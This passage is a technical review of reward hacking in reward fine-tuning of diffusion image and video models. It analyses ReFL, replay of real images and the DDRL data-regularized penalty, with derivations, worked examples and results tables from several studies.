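Adding the real images left the reward at 0.79 and closed 60% of the remaining FID gap to the original model. Such comparisons at equal reward are rare in work on replay.

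The experiment is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it looks. Training on real photographs should make a model's images more like other real photographs whether or not the model was exploiting the reward. The method also optimizes the reward only mildly, since the model only imitates images that the original model had already generated and can't easily reach the strange images that a reward model misjudges most. The experiment mainly shows that replay reduces the damage from training repeatedly on a small set of generated images.

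Some damage remained even with replay. Nine people compared the fine-tuned model with the original on each of the 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven thought the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. On image quality, at least seven preferred the original model in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Lee and colleagues also noticed oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety for some prompts. They suspect that the saturation came from their labels, because people had marked similar images as good.

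A simpler alternative to fine-tuning is to generate 16 images with the original model and keep the four with the highest reward. Compared with this method, the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better by 20% to 10%, but lost on quality by 3% to 20%.

### ReFL step by step

Because ReFL, the method from Xu and colleagues, follows the reward model's gradient, it raises the reward faster than imitation does, and it can push the model towards images that it would never have drawn before. Each round of training goes as follows:

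1. Take a real image and its caption, and update the weights to reduce the denoising loss.
2. Take a user's prompt and a fresh array of noise. Run between 30 and 39 of the 40 denoising steps, choosing the number at random, without storing what is needed for gradients.
3. Run one more step with gradients switched on, and use its output to predict the finished image in a single jump.
4. Decode that prediction into pixels, score it with ImageReward, and update the weights to raise the score.

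The partial run stops late because ImageReward can't judge early predictions. Xu and colleagues found that all predictions scored poorly during the first 15 steps, and that good images were clearly distinguishable from bad ones only after about 30. They also tried always using the last step, and report that training became very unstable. Clark and colleagues later got high rewards from the last step alone, so the instability may depend on other details of the setup.

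Xu and colleagues write the reward loss as

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\phi\big(r(\hat{x}_0, c)\big)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\phi$ a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Anyone implementing this should be careful, because minimising the formula as printed would push positive rewards down. The code they released uses $\max(0,\; 2 - r)$ instead, which pushes the reward up until it reaches 2 and then stops. ImageReward scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only about one ordinary image in 44 scores above 2. The ReLU is therefore a modest safeguard in its own right, since an image that already scores above 2 no longer contributes to the update.

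Each batch used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained 64 real image-text pairs and 64 reward prompts. The real pairs came from a 625,000-image subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. The subset was selected by predicted aesthetic score. The reward prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts people had typed into Stable Diffusion.

Replay adds roughly 8% to the network's computation, assuming a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Each reward update needs about 35 passes through the network before the gradient step, whereas a replay update needs only one forward and one backward pass. Replay also needs no second copy of the model in memory.

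### What the real images protect

The pretrained weights already nearly minimize the denoising loss on the pretraining data. At the start of reward training, the average gradient from replaying this data is therefore close to zero, and it grows only as the reward moves the weights away from their pretrained values.

A rough calculation shows where the two forces balance. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the weights, $g$ for the gradient of the average reward $J$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the denoising loss at the pretrained weights. For small changes,

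$$L_{\text{denoise}} - \lambda J \;\approx\; \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta - \lambda\, g^\top \Delta$$

The minimum is at

$$\Delta = \lambda H^{-1} g$$

Replay therefore acts like a set of springs pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values. The springs are stiffer in directions where moving the weights would do more harm to the model's predictions on real images, and they exert no pull in directions where $H$ is zero.

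At this balance point, the reward has risen by $\lambda\, g^\top H^{-1} g$ and the denoising loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 g^\top H^{-1} g$. Halving the reward weight therefore halves the gain in reward but quarters the rise in denoising loss. The approximation fails once the weights have moved far, and a short run may stop before the balance point. Still, the approximation explains why a small reward weight can raise the reward with little increase in denoising loss.

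How much replay helps against reward hacking depends on which changes to the model's weights the replay loss barely constrains. The replay loss uses noised photographs with web captions, while the reward loss uses the model's own partly denoised images with user prompts. The differences in images and in text both matter.

Xu and colleagues found that many user prompts contain phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which people add in the hope of a better picture. Ordinary web captions seldom include these phrases. The model can therefore learn to add heavy ornament to its images when a prompt contains them, with barely any change in its predictions for captioned photographs.

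Replay also differs from reward training in its images, which are noised photographs rather than the model's own partly denoised output. Suppose the model learns to add a fine grain during the last few denoising steps. If it does this for every input, its predictions on lightly noised photographs get worse, and the replay loss rises and discourages the change. But if it adds the grain only when the partly denoised image has the typical look of its own output, the replay loss can stay low. ReFL applies its reward gradient only in the last quarter of the denoising steps, where the model settles fine detail, so these steps are a likely place for hacking to appear.

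Replay helps the model stay able to reconstruct the full range of images in the replay set. This corresponds to the forward-KL direction described earlier, which Ye and colleagues later used as the basis for a reinforcement learning method. But replay also never penalises a bad generated image directly. In ReFL, only the reward model evaluates generated images, and a hacked image is one that the reward model scores incorrectly.

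ReFL doesn't train the early denoising steps directly, but every step uses the same weights, so an update meant for fine detail can also change how the model lays out a scene. Replay guards against this because it draws noise levels from the whole range. *ImageReFL* (2025) uses a blunter method, running the original model for the early steps and a fine-tuned one for the later steps. The paper reports that ordinary ReFL makes images for the same prompt much less varied. In its study, 20 participants cast 4,800 votes and preferred the two-model version to ReFL for variety and for matching the prompt. The drawback is that two sets of weights must be stored and served.

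### Choosing the images, the ratio and the weight

The safest source of replay images is a random sample of the original pretraining data, because the pretrained model already fits it, but most of the work described here used other data. Lee et al. and Xu et al. both used 625,000 images with high aesthetic scores, fewer than one in 8,000 of the images in LAION-5B. Zhang et al. used 12 million images with an aesthetic score above 6.

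A subset chosen for beauty changes what replay does. The pretrained model is no longer at the minimum of the replay loss, so the loss has some gradient $h$ even before the reward has any effect. The balance point becomes

$$\Delta = H^{-1}(\lambda g - h)$$

and the weights move even when $\lambda$ is zero. The model drifts towards the filtered images, and it gets little protection for everything the filter removed, which may include dull snapshots, diagrams and screenshots that some users will want.

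This can also make the results misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, four with replay and one without. They also reported an aesthetic score, which none of the methods used as a reward.

| Training | Replay | Aesthetic score, user prompts | Aesthetic score, PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | – | 5.783 | 5.269 |
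| Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning | yes | 5.918 | 5.477 |
| RAFT | yes | 5.881 | 5.413 |
| ReFL | yes | 5.845 | 5.402 |
| Reward-weighted | yes | 5.821 | 5.363 |
| DRaFT | no | 5.645 | 5.279 |

PartiPrompts is a separate set of more than 1,600 difficult prompts. On both sets, every method with replay improved on the original model's aesthetic score by more than DRaFT did, and on user prompts DRaFT lowered the score. The replay images all had aesthetic scores above 6, while the original model averaged 5.783, so training on those images would be expected to raise the score even without a reward. The gains therefore don't establish that replay protects beauty. For the four methods with replay, the aesthetic score is not a properly held-out reward, because it helped to choose their training data. It also did not reveal reward hacking in ReFL, whose score rose even though Zhang and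 colleagues considered its images hacked.

To separate these effects, a developer can do a control run that trains on the replay images alone, with the reward weight set to zero, for as many updates as the real run. Any change in the control run comes from the data. If the model already drifts a lot, the replay set is too different from the pretraining data, and mixing in unfiltered images should help. The control run is especially useful for developers who can't get the original data, which is common with open-weight models, because they are guessing at what the model learned from.

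The captions should be chosen as carefully as the images. If reward training uses long prompts full of style words, a replay set with only short web captions does little to prevent reward hacking on those prompts. One could recaption some of the real images in the style of users' prompts, and include plain drawings and simple scenes as well as elaborate ones, so that the model continues to train on examples of what "simple" looks like.

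The usual mixing ratio is one real pair for each reward prompt. Lee and colleagues tried a larger share of real images, following earlier work on language models, and found that it made little difference. They suspected that their replay set was too small to benefit. A simpler explanation may be that the code averages each loss over its own batch. In that case, adding real pairs makes the replay gradient less noisy but no stronger on average, and strengthening replay requires raising its weight or updating on it more often.

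The reward weight $\lambda = 0.001$ can't be carried over from one reward to another. Typical ImageReward scores differ by about 1, but the HPSv2 scores in the previous section differed by only a few hundredths, so the same weight would give HPSv2 much less influence. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses if they share one Adam optimiser, but if each has its own, the division largely cancels $\lambda$ and the reward updates stay nearly full size however small it is.

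It makes sense to try several weights, perhaps each three times larger than the last, and compare the generated images at the same reward.

### What people preferred

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three other methods, using ImageReward as the reward for all four. *Dataset filtering* fine-tunes the model on real images and on its own highest- and lowest-scoring images, with "Weird image." added to the prompts of the low-scoring ones. *RAFT* generates many images, trains on the best, and can repeat this for several rounds. The third is the reward-weighted method from Lee and colleagues, with $\beta = 0.5$. Annotators ranked the images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. A trained model's win rate is the percentage of comparisons it won against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

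| Method | Real images in training | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, designed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | yes | 58.79% | 58.49% |
| Dataset filtering | yes | 55.17% | 51.72% |
| RAFT, one round | no | 49.86% | 42.31% |
| Reward-weighted | yes | 39.52% | 43.33% |
| RAFT, two rounds | no | 30.85% | 33.02% |
| RAFT, three rounds | no | 20.97% | 26.19% |

ReFL did best, but the table compares whole methods. Xu and colleagues do not report a ReFL run without the real pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of replay. RAFT's steady decline is what one would expect from a model trained only on its own output, though the reward-weighted method used real images and still did worse than the model without fine-tuning.

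Xu and colleagues attribute the reward-weighted method's failure to its weights. The method needs rewards between 0 and 1, so they rescaled the ImageReward scores to put the worst image at 0 and the best at 1. A mediocre image then gets an intermediate weight, and the model still learns to imitate it. The loss never pushes the model away from a bad image, whereas ReFL's gradient pushes it away from any image that scores below the cap.

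The ReFL run in this comparison was also short. All the methods used one pass over 20,000 samples, which is only about 300 updates at 64 real pairs per batch. In a related comparison on user prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 0.61. A win rate of 59% at that point shows that moderate training with ReFL can improve images, but it is weak evidence about what happens if training continues.

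### Hacking despite replay

Zhang and colleagues trained for much longer, using 1.5 million prompts and 128 GPUs. They ran each method until its reward stopped rising, except for RAFT, which diverged. In these runs, as described earlier, ReFL produced images full of ornament and noise.

Their ReFL settings included real images, with 12 real pairs alongside 12 reward prompts on each GPU and the same reward weight of 0.001 as in the original paper. Replay at these settings therefore did not prevent reward hacking in a long run. They report only this one reward weight, so a smaller weight, which would make replay relatively stronger, might have prevented it.

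The average reward was 1.290, well below the cap of 2 in the released ReFL code. If Zhang and colleagues used the same cap, training would still have been pushing most images toward higher rewards when the noise appeared, so the cap would have been too high to stop the noise.

Images can score that high without being strange. Xu and colleagues also generated 64 images for each prompt with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the one that ImageReward scored highest. These images averaged 1.34, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues' ReFL model, and won 73% of comparisons with single images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two experiments used different base models and test prompts, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but an unmodified model can evidently produce images that score about this high and that people like. ReFL produced strange images with a similar score, even with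 replay.

The other methods in the comparison also suggest that replay is not decisive. RAFT diverged even with 32 real pairs per GPU. DRaFT, which had no replay but trained only a low-rank adapter, ranked third, one place above ReFL. The reward-weighted method came second, although it had done worse than the original model in Xu and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues gave it far more prompts and real images, and generated its training pictures continuously instead of reusing a fixed set, so the earlier result may have been partly due to the smaller scale.

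The top-ranked reinforcement learning method used replay less often than ReFL did. In each round, it made five reward updates, then one update on real pairs from the same 12 million images, whereas ReFL alternated between the two. More frequent replay therefore can't be the reason people preferred the reinforcement learning images. More likely reasons are that the reinforcement learning method reached a lower reward, made smaller and clipped updates, and perhaps that it doesn't use the reward model's gradient.

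Zhang and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning method with and without replay, training both versions for the same number of iterations and generating images from the same starting noise. Without replay, the images were grainier and looked less realistic. This is direct evidence that replay helps against the kind of artifact that reward hacking produces, but it consists of a few example images with no measurements. The comparison also matches the two versions by iterations rather than reward, so stopping the version without replay earlier might have given equally clean images.

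### ReFL without the real images

Many people who use ReFL probably train without replay. Xu and colleagues distribute ReFL as a Python package that can start a training run in four lines of code. Its training code generates images from prompts and updates the weights on the reward alone, with no denoising loss and no real images.

The code still multiplies the reward loss by 0.001. Because there is no second loss to balance, Adam cancels most of this scaling. The default run length of only 100 updates limits reward optimization more than the multiplier does.

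Later descriptions of ReFL differ on whether it includes replay. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the objective as the pretraining loss combined with a weighted reward. *Prompt Optimizer of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Abstract Concept Understanding* (2024), which applies ReFL to SDXL, also keeps a pretraining loss to limit over-optimisation. But *Hyper-SD* (2024), a method for generating images in very few steps, defines the ReFL loss as only the negative reward, and *OneReward* (2025), on image editing and filling, also describes ReFL with just the reward term.

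When a paper reports that ReFL hacked its reward, the run may not have included replay, which was part of the original method. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), for example, lists a higher risk of reward hacking among the inevitable drawbacks of training on reward gradients. The long run by Zhang and colleagues supports that view even with replay, but a result from the released code would not be evidence for or against replay.

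Two papers address reward hacking by modifying the reward signal. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) shows a ReFL-style run in which the target reward keeps climbing after HPSv3, the held-out reward, has started to fall. It gives less weight to images whose reward is uncertain, which keeps training stable for longer and leads to better scores. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that reward models are least reliable where a small change in the input or in the reward model's weights changes the score sharply. It therefore takes gradients from a smoothed version of the reward model.

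Both approaches address the reward model's errors on some generated images, which replay doesn't fix. They should combine well with replay, because a more reliable reward gradient doesn't keep the model from forgetting the many kinds of image that the reward prompts don't cover.

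## Using the denoising loss as the penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for image models usually relies on the frozen-model penalty instead of replay. In December 2025, Ye and colleagues proposed replacing that penalty with the denoising loss on a fixed set of captioned images or videos, a method they call data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL). Each update closely resembles ReFL's mixture of reward and replay, but they derive the replay term from a KL divergence. They compare DDRL with two reinforcement learning methods that have no replay.

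### Why the frozen-model penalty can miss hacking

The frozen-model penalty compares two networks along the fine-tuned model's own path from noise to image:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{pre}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T}\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_{0:T}$ is the sequence of arrays from pure noise to the finished image. At each step, both networks receive the same partly denoised array $x_t$.

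Ye and colleagues object to using arrays that the fine-tuned model produces. As the reward rises, these half-cleaned arrays start to look unlike any that the frozen model saw in training. The frozen model's predictions for them may be poor, so agreement with it is little assurance that the image is good. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large shift by the last step.

Their evidence comes from training Cosmos2.5, an NVIDIA model that generates physically realistic video, with a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the highest value they tried. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training, but noise textures appeared in the videos from later checkpoints.

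A stable KL therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the formula correctly measures how far sampling has moved from the frozen model's, even for samples unlike the training data. Suppose the fine-tuned model puts a texture on every video and the frozen model does so with probability $q$. The KL must then be at least $\log(1/q)$, so a KL that settles at 10 still permits a texture that the frozen model would produce once in about 22,000 videos. The noise may have appeared simply because it increased the reward by more than it increased the penalty.

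One could test this by letting the frozen model take over partway through generating a textured video. If the finished video is clean, the frozen model's predictions were sound and the penalty was too weak. If the texture remains, the explanation from Ye and colleagues becomes much more plausible.

### From forward KL to the denoising loss

Forward KL avoids the problem by averaging over images that the fine-tuned model did not generate. It also equals the denoising loss, apart from a constant and the weight on each noise level.

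Take a real image $x_0$ with caption $c$ and add noise in $T$ small steps, each a draw from a known Gaussian $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$. The model produces the same kind of sequence in the opposite direction, with steps $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The forward KL between the two kinds of sequence is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\text{data}}(x_0\mid c) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) - \log p(x_T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

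The noising steps run from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ and the model's steps run back again, so they are hard to compare as they stand. Bayes' rule reverses the noising steps. For $t\ge 2$,

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) = q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\;\frac{q(x_t\mid x_0)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_0)}$$

In the sum of logarithms, each denominator cancels the numerator of the step before it, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) = \log q(x_T\mid x_0) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\log q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$$

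Now put this back into $D$ and collect everything that doesn't depend on the weights into a constant $C$:

$$D = C + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1,c)\big]$$

Each KL term compares two Gaussians with the same spread $s_t$, so it equals the squared distance between their means divided by $2s_t^2$. One formula gives both means. It uses the true noise $\epsilon$ for the first and the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ for the second, so the means differ by $k_t(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta)$, where $k_t$ is a known number. The last term is also a squared error plus a constant. The result is

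$$D = C' + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

with $w_t = k_t^2/2s_t^2$ for $t \ge 2$ and a similar known weight for $t=1$. Minimising the weighted denoising loss on real images is therefore the same as minimising the forward KL from the data to the model.

The constant depends on the unknown distribution of real images, so the loss shows whether the KL has risen or fallen but not how large it is. Ordinary training usually replaces $w_t$ with simpler weights, which changes how much each noise level counts. For flow models, *Advantage Weighted Matching* gives the corresponding bound on the likelihood, with weight $(1-t)/t$ on the squared velocity error. This weight is largest for nearly clean images.

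### The objective and its optimum

Simply exchanging reverse KL for forward KL would change what training aims for. The best model would no longer be $p^*$, the pretrained distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. To keep an optimum of that form, Ye and colleagues pass the reward through a transform, $f(u) = -\exp(-u)$:

$$\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[f\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)-Z}{\beta}\right)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta), \qquad Z = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

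Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the penalty images for the prompt, and $Z$ is a kind of average reward. The transformed reward increases with the original reward, but flattens out just below zero for very high rewards and drops steeply for low ones.

To find the optimum, treat the probability of each image as a free number and add a multiplier $\mu$ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

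$$f\!\left(\frac{r-Z}{\beta}\right) + \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_\theta} - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_\theta = \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\mu - f\big((r-Z)/\beta\big)}$$

With $f(u)=-\exp(-u)$ and $\mu=0$, this becomes

$$p_\theta(x\mid c) = p_{\text{data}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)-Z}{\beta}\right)$$

The definition of $Z$ makes these probabilities sum to one, so $\mu=0$ is the right choice. The objective is concave, so there is no other maximum, and this result is the theorem behind DDRL.

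The optimum has the same form as with the frozen-model penalty, except that the images used for the penalty replace the pretrained model's images. It is therefore just as vulnerable to a mistaken reward.

DDRL's theoretical advantages are narrower. A developer can choose images for the penalty that contain no known exploits, and the penalty doesn't depend on the frozen model's predictions for unfamiliar arrays.

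### The algorithm

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a prompt $c$ and a penalty image that has this prompt as its caption.
2. Generate a group of $N$ images for the prompt with the current model, and score them.
3. Convert each score $r^n$ into an advantage, $A^n = (r^n-\text{mean})/(\beta\cdot\text{std})$, using the group's mean and standard deviation.
4. At each denoising step chosen for training, add fresh noise $\epsilon^n$ to the penalty image to get $\tilde{x}_t^n$, and compute the loss below.
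5. Add up the losses and update the weights.

$$L_t^n = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t^n,c,t)-\epsilon^n\rVert^2 \;-\; A^n\log p_\theta(x_t^n\mid x_{t+1}^n,c)$$

The first term is replay and the second is the usual reinforcement learning update. Because $\beta$ divides the advantage, a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence.

The two terms are similar. *Advantage Weighted Matching* proves that, apart from errors from taking finite steps, raising $\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ amounts to denoising training with the slightly cleaner array, instead of the fully clean image, as the target. DDRL therefore applies a denoising loss to the penalty images with a fixed weight, and a noisier version of the same loss to its own images with weight $A^n$. Below-average images get a negative weight, so the update pushes the model away from them. Lee and colleagues' 2023 reward-weighted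 method used a similar mixture but with only positive weights, and Xu and colleagues blamed the lack of negative weights for its poor results.

DDRL also fixes one weakness of replay in ReFL, the mismatch between replay captions and reward prompts, by using the same prompt for the penalty image and the generated images.

The data penalty doesn't fix the other weakness, because it is never computed on the model's own half-finished images. The frozen model is applied to those images, though its predictions may be poor on unfamiliar ones.

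With eight images per prompt and ten trained steps, the denoising loss adds 80 network evaluations per prompt. Ye and colleagues also tried a reduced version that computes the loss at one random noise level for each generated image, which adds eight. They consider it as effective as the full version. For video generated from text, the reduced version earned an average reward of 0.636, compared with 0.627 for the full version. For video generated from a starting image, it earned 0.143, compared with 0.180 for the full version and 0.079 for the untrained model, so it lost more than a third of the gain.

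### What the missing transform could change

The algorithm leaves out the transform $f$ and multiplies the log-probability by the normalised reward itself, probably because $f$ can produce numbers too large for single-precision arithmetic. In the video experiments $\beta$ is 0.01, so an image one standard deviation below its group's average has an advantage of −100, which $f$ would turn into about $-2.7\times10^{43}$.

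Dropping $f$ makes little difference for rewards close to $Z$, because $f(u)\approx -1+u$ when $u$ is small and the constant doesn't affect the best solution. Dropping it can make a large difference for an exploit with a very high reward.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and a prompt has only three possible kinds of image: plain, good and hacked. They make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the penalty images. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and the reward of 5 is a mistake.

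Under the theorem, each kind's share is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}\,e^{r}$:

$$0.50\times e^0 = 0.500, \qquad 0.49\times e^1 = 1.332, \qquad 0.01\times e^5 = 1.484$$

These add up to 3.316, so the hacked images get $1.484/3.316$, or about 45%.

Without the transform, the objective is the plain reward minus the same data penalty. The derivative condition becomes $r + p_{\text{data}}/p_\theta = \mu$, so $p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}/(\mu - r)$. The shares must sum to one:

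$$\frac{0.50}{\mu} + \frac{0.49}{\mu-1} + \frac{0.01}{\mu-5} = 1$$

The solution with positive shares is $\mu\approx5.01285$, and the hacked images get $0.01/0.01285$, or about 78%.

The transform helps because it compresses differences between high rewards. With $Z=\log 3.316\approx1.20$, the transformed rewards are −3.32 for plain images, −1.22 for good ones and −0.02 for hacked ones. The gap between hacked and good images shrinks from 4 to 1.2.

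The difference is starker if the penalty images are 50% plain, 50% good and 0% hacked. Under the theorem, the model then produces no hacked images, because zero times $e^5$ is zero. Without the transform, hacked images increase the penalty only by taking probability away from the other two kinds. As long as the model produces any hacked images, $\mu$ must equal 5, which leaves $0.50/5 = 10\%$ for plain images and $0.50/4 = 12.5\%$ for good ones. The remaining 77.5% are hacked.

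| Penalty images (plain, good, hacked) | Objective | Plain | Good | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, 1% | With the transform | 15.1% | 40.2% | 44.8% |
| 50%, 49%, 1% | Plain reward | 10.0% | 12.2% | 77.8% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | With the transform | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | Plain reward | 10.0% | 12.5% | 77.5% |

A larger $\beta$ would also remove the hacked images, but it would barely increase the share of good ones. When the penalty data contains no hacked images, their share of the output under the plain objective is $1-0.225\beta$, which reaches zero only when $\beta$ is about 4.4. At that strength, good images make up 56% of the output, compared with the original 50%. The objective with the transform reaches 73% at $\beta=1$.

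*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, derives the same formula for a plain reward with a forward-KL penalty. It also shows that if the best option scores at least $\Delta$ higher than every other, the others together get at most $\beta(1-q)/\Delta$ of the probability, where $q$ is the best option's original share. In the first example this limit is $0.99/4$, so the hacked images get at least 75%. Making hacked images rarer in the data hardly changes the limit.

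Real runs differ from the example partly because DDRL normalises the rewards. Before the division by $\beta$, a single hacked image in a group of 24 can therefore be at most 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, however high its score. Once 78% of the images are hacked, each hacked image is only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. But normalisation magnifies trivial differences when all the images in a group score about the same, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

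The model must also generate a hacked image before reinforcement learning can reward it. If 1% of its images are hacked, about one in five groups of 24 will contain at least one. Training usually lasts a few hundred updates and probably stops well short of any optimum. The example therefore doesn't predict that DDRL will hack its reward, but it does mean the theorem can't explain DDRL's successes.

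### Legible text without posters

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on images by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. The reward measures how many letters must change to turn the text an OCR program reads in the image into the requested text, and earlier experiments had shown that it is easy to exploit. The penalty used images sampled from the base model.

They compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO, which uses the frozen-model penalty, and with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty and starts every image in a group from the same noise. The vote column shows the percentage of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost. (The paper illustrates this measure with 40% wins and 18% losses and gives the result as 32, but it should be 22.)

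| Model | Legible text | Net votes against DDRL | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.566 | – | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 |

The three scores on the right are held-out rewards. DDRL left them almost unchanged, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lowered all three. The example images are consistent with the scores. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tended to draw large, centred lettering on simplified backgrounds, while DDRL kept more of the original scene.

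DDRL's slightly lower text score favours it in this comparison, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference. DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in legible text, and Flow-GRPO's ImageReward fell by 0.10. If ImageReward had fallen in proportion to the gain in text score, stopping Flow-GRPO at DDRL's text score of 0.823 would have reduced that drop by less than 0.01. Damage can build up faster near the end of a run, so a comparison at the same reward would still be useful.

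The adapters don't explain the difference either. Ye and colleagues trained DDRL with a low-rank adapter of rank 32, a setting they took from Flow-GRPO. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) confirms that the released Flow-GRPO models for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also use rank 32. The DanceGRPO baseline is a modified version of the Flow-GRPO setup, so all three methods very probably used adapters of the same size. If so, an adapter of this size did not prevent reward hacking by itself.

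The learning rate is a more serious concern. Ye and colleagues lowered it from 0.0003 to 0.0001 because DDRL was more stable at the lower rate, but they don't say whether they also lowered it for the other methods. If they didn't, larger updates may have caused some of the damage seen with those methods.

DanceGRPO is the closest thing here to DDRL without its penalty, so the 53-point gap is some of the better evidence for replay in reinforcement learning. The evidence would be stronger without the shared starting noise, which makes the images in each group more alike and may affect what the model learns.

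Ye and colleagues don't report two important measurements. They give no human votes between DDRL and the original image model, so it isn't clear that people preferred the trained model's pictures overall. They also don't measure diversity directly, but infer from the stable held-out rewards that DDRL preserves it. All three rewards score one image at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety.

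### Real or generated penalty images

Developers who have an open-weight model but not its training data can still use DDRL by computing the penalty on the base model's own samples, which they can generate for any prompt. The penalty then approximates the forward KL from the pretrained model instead of from real images, so it helps preserve both the variety of the pretrained model's outputs and their faults.

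The base model often misspells text, so the penalty in this experiment sometimes trained the new model to reproduce misspelled signs while the OCR reward trained it to correct them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the lettering in their penalty images is inaccurate, but say that the images still provide plenty of background detail. The conflict over lettering apparently did little harm, because the OCR reward ignores background detail and the denoising loss had a weight of only 0.001.

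Generating several images per prompt and using an OCR program to keep only the correctly spelled ones could put the exploit into the penalty data, because the program would be more likely to accept large, upright letters. Under the theorem, even a few such images matter, since a share of 1% became 45% in the example above. A person should check at least some of the penalty images for known flaws.

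Generated images also depend on the sampler. Ye and colleagues generated theirs with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Guided images follow the prompt more closely than images the network generates without guidance. Training on them therefore changes the network even without a reward, just as replay on a filtered set of beautiful photographs does. The control run from the previous section, with the reward weight set to zero, would also measure this effect.

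For video, Ye and colleagues used real clips from the high-quality dataset on which they had just fine-tuned the base model. These clips are close to ideal because the model already fits them, so the penalty alone would barely change the model at the start of training. Each run uses at most 8,000 clips, which is surprisingly few. Ye and colleagues don't compare real and generated penalty data on the same task, so their results show only that each kind can work.

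### Video results and use in Cosmos-Predict2.5

The video experiments used about a million GPU hours. Their main reward was the average of VideoAlign's scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality.

| Average reward | Original | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, from text | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| 2 billion parameters, from an image | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
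| 14 billion parameters, from text | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
| 14 billion parameters, from an image | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |

In every setting, voters on balance preferred DDRL to the original model and to both other methods, though many of the voters were co-authors. DDRL also raised all three component scores for the smaller model. DanceGRPO lowered text alignment, but DDRL raised it from 1.69 to 1.76 for videos generated from text.

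The comparison with Flow-GRPO is uneven for the smaller model. Flow-GRPO generated its training videos in 10 denoising steps and DDRL in 20, so the penalty isn't the only difference between them. Flow-GRPO's reward also didn't rise, so voters compared DDRL with a model that had learned almost nothing. The text-to-video result for the larger model is more persuasive, because DDRL had both the highest reward and the most favourable votes.

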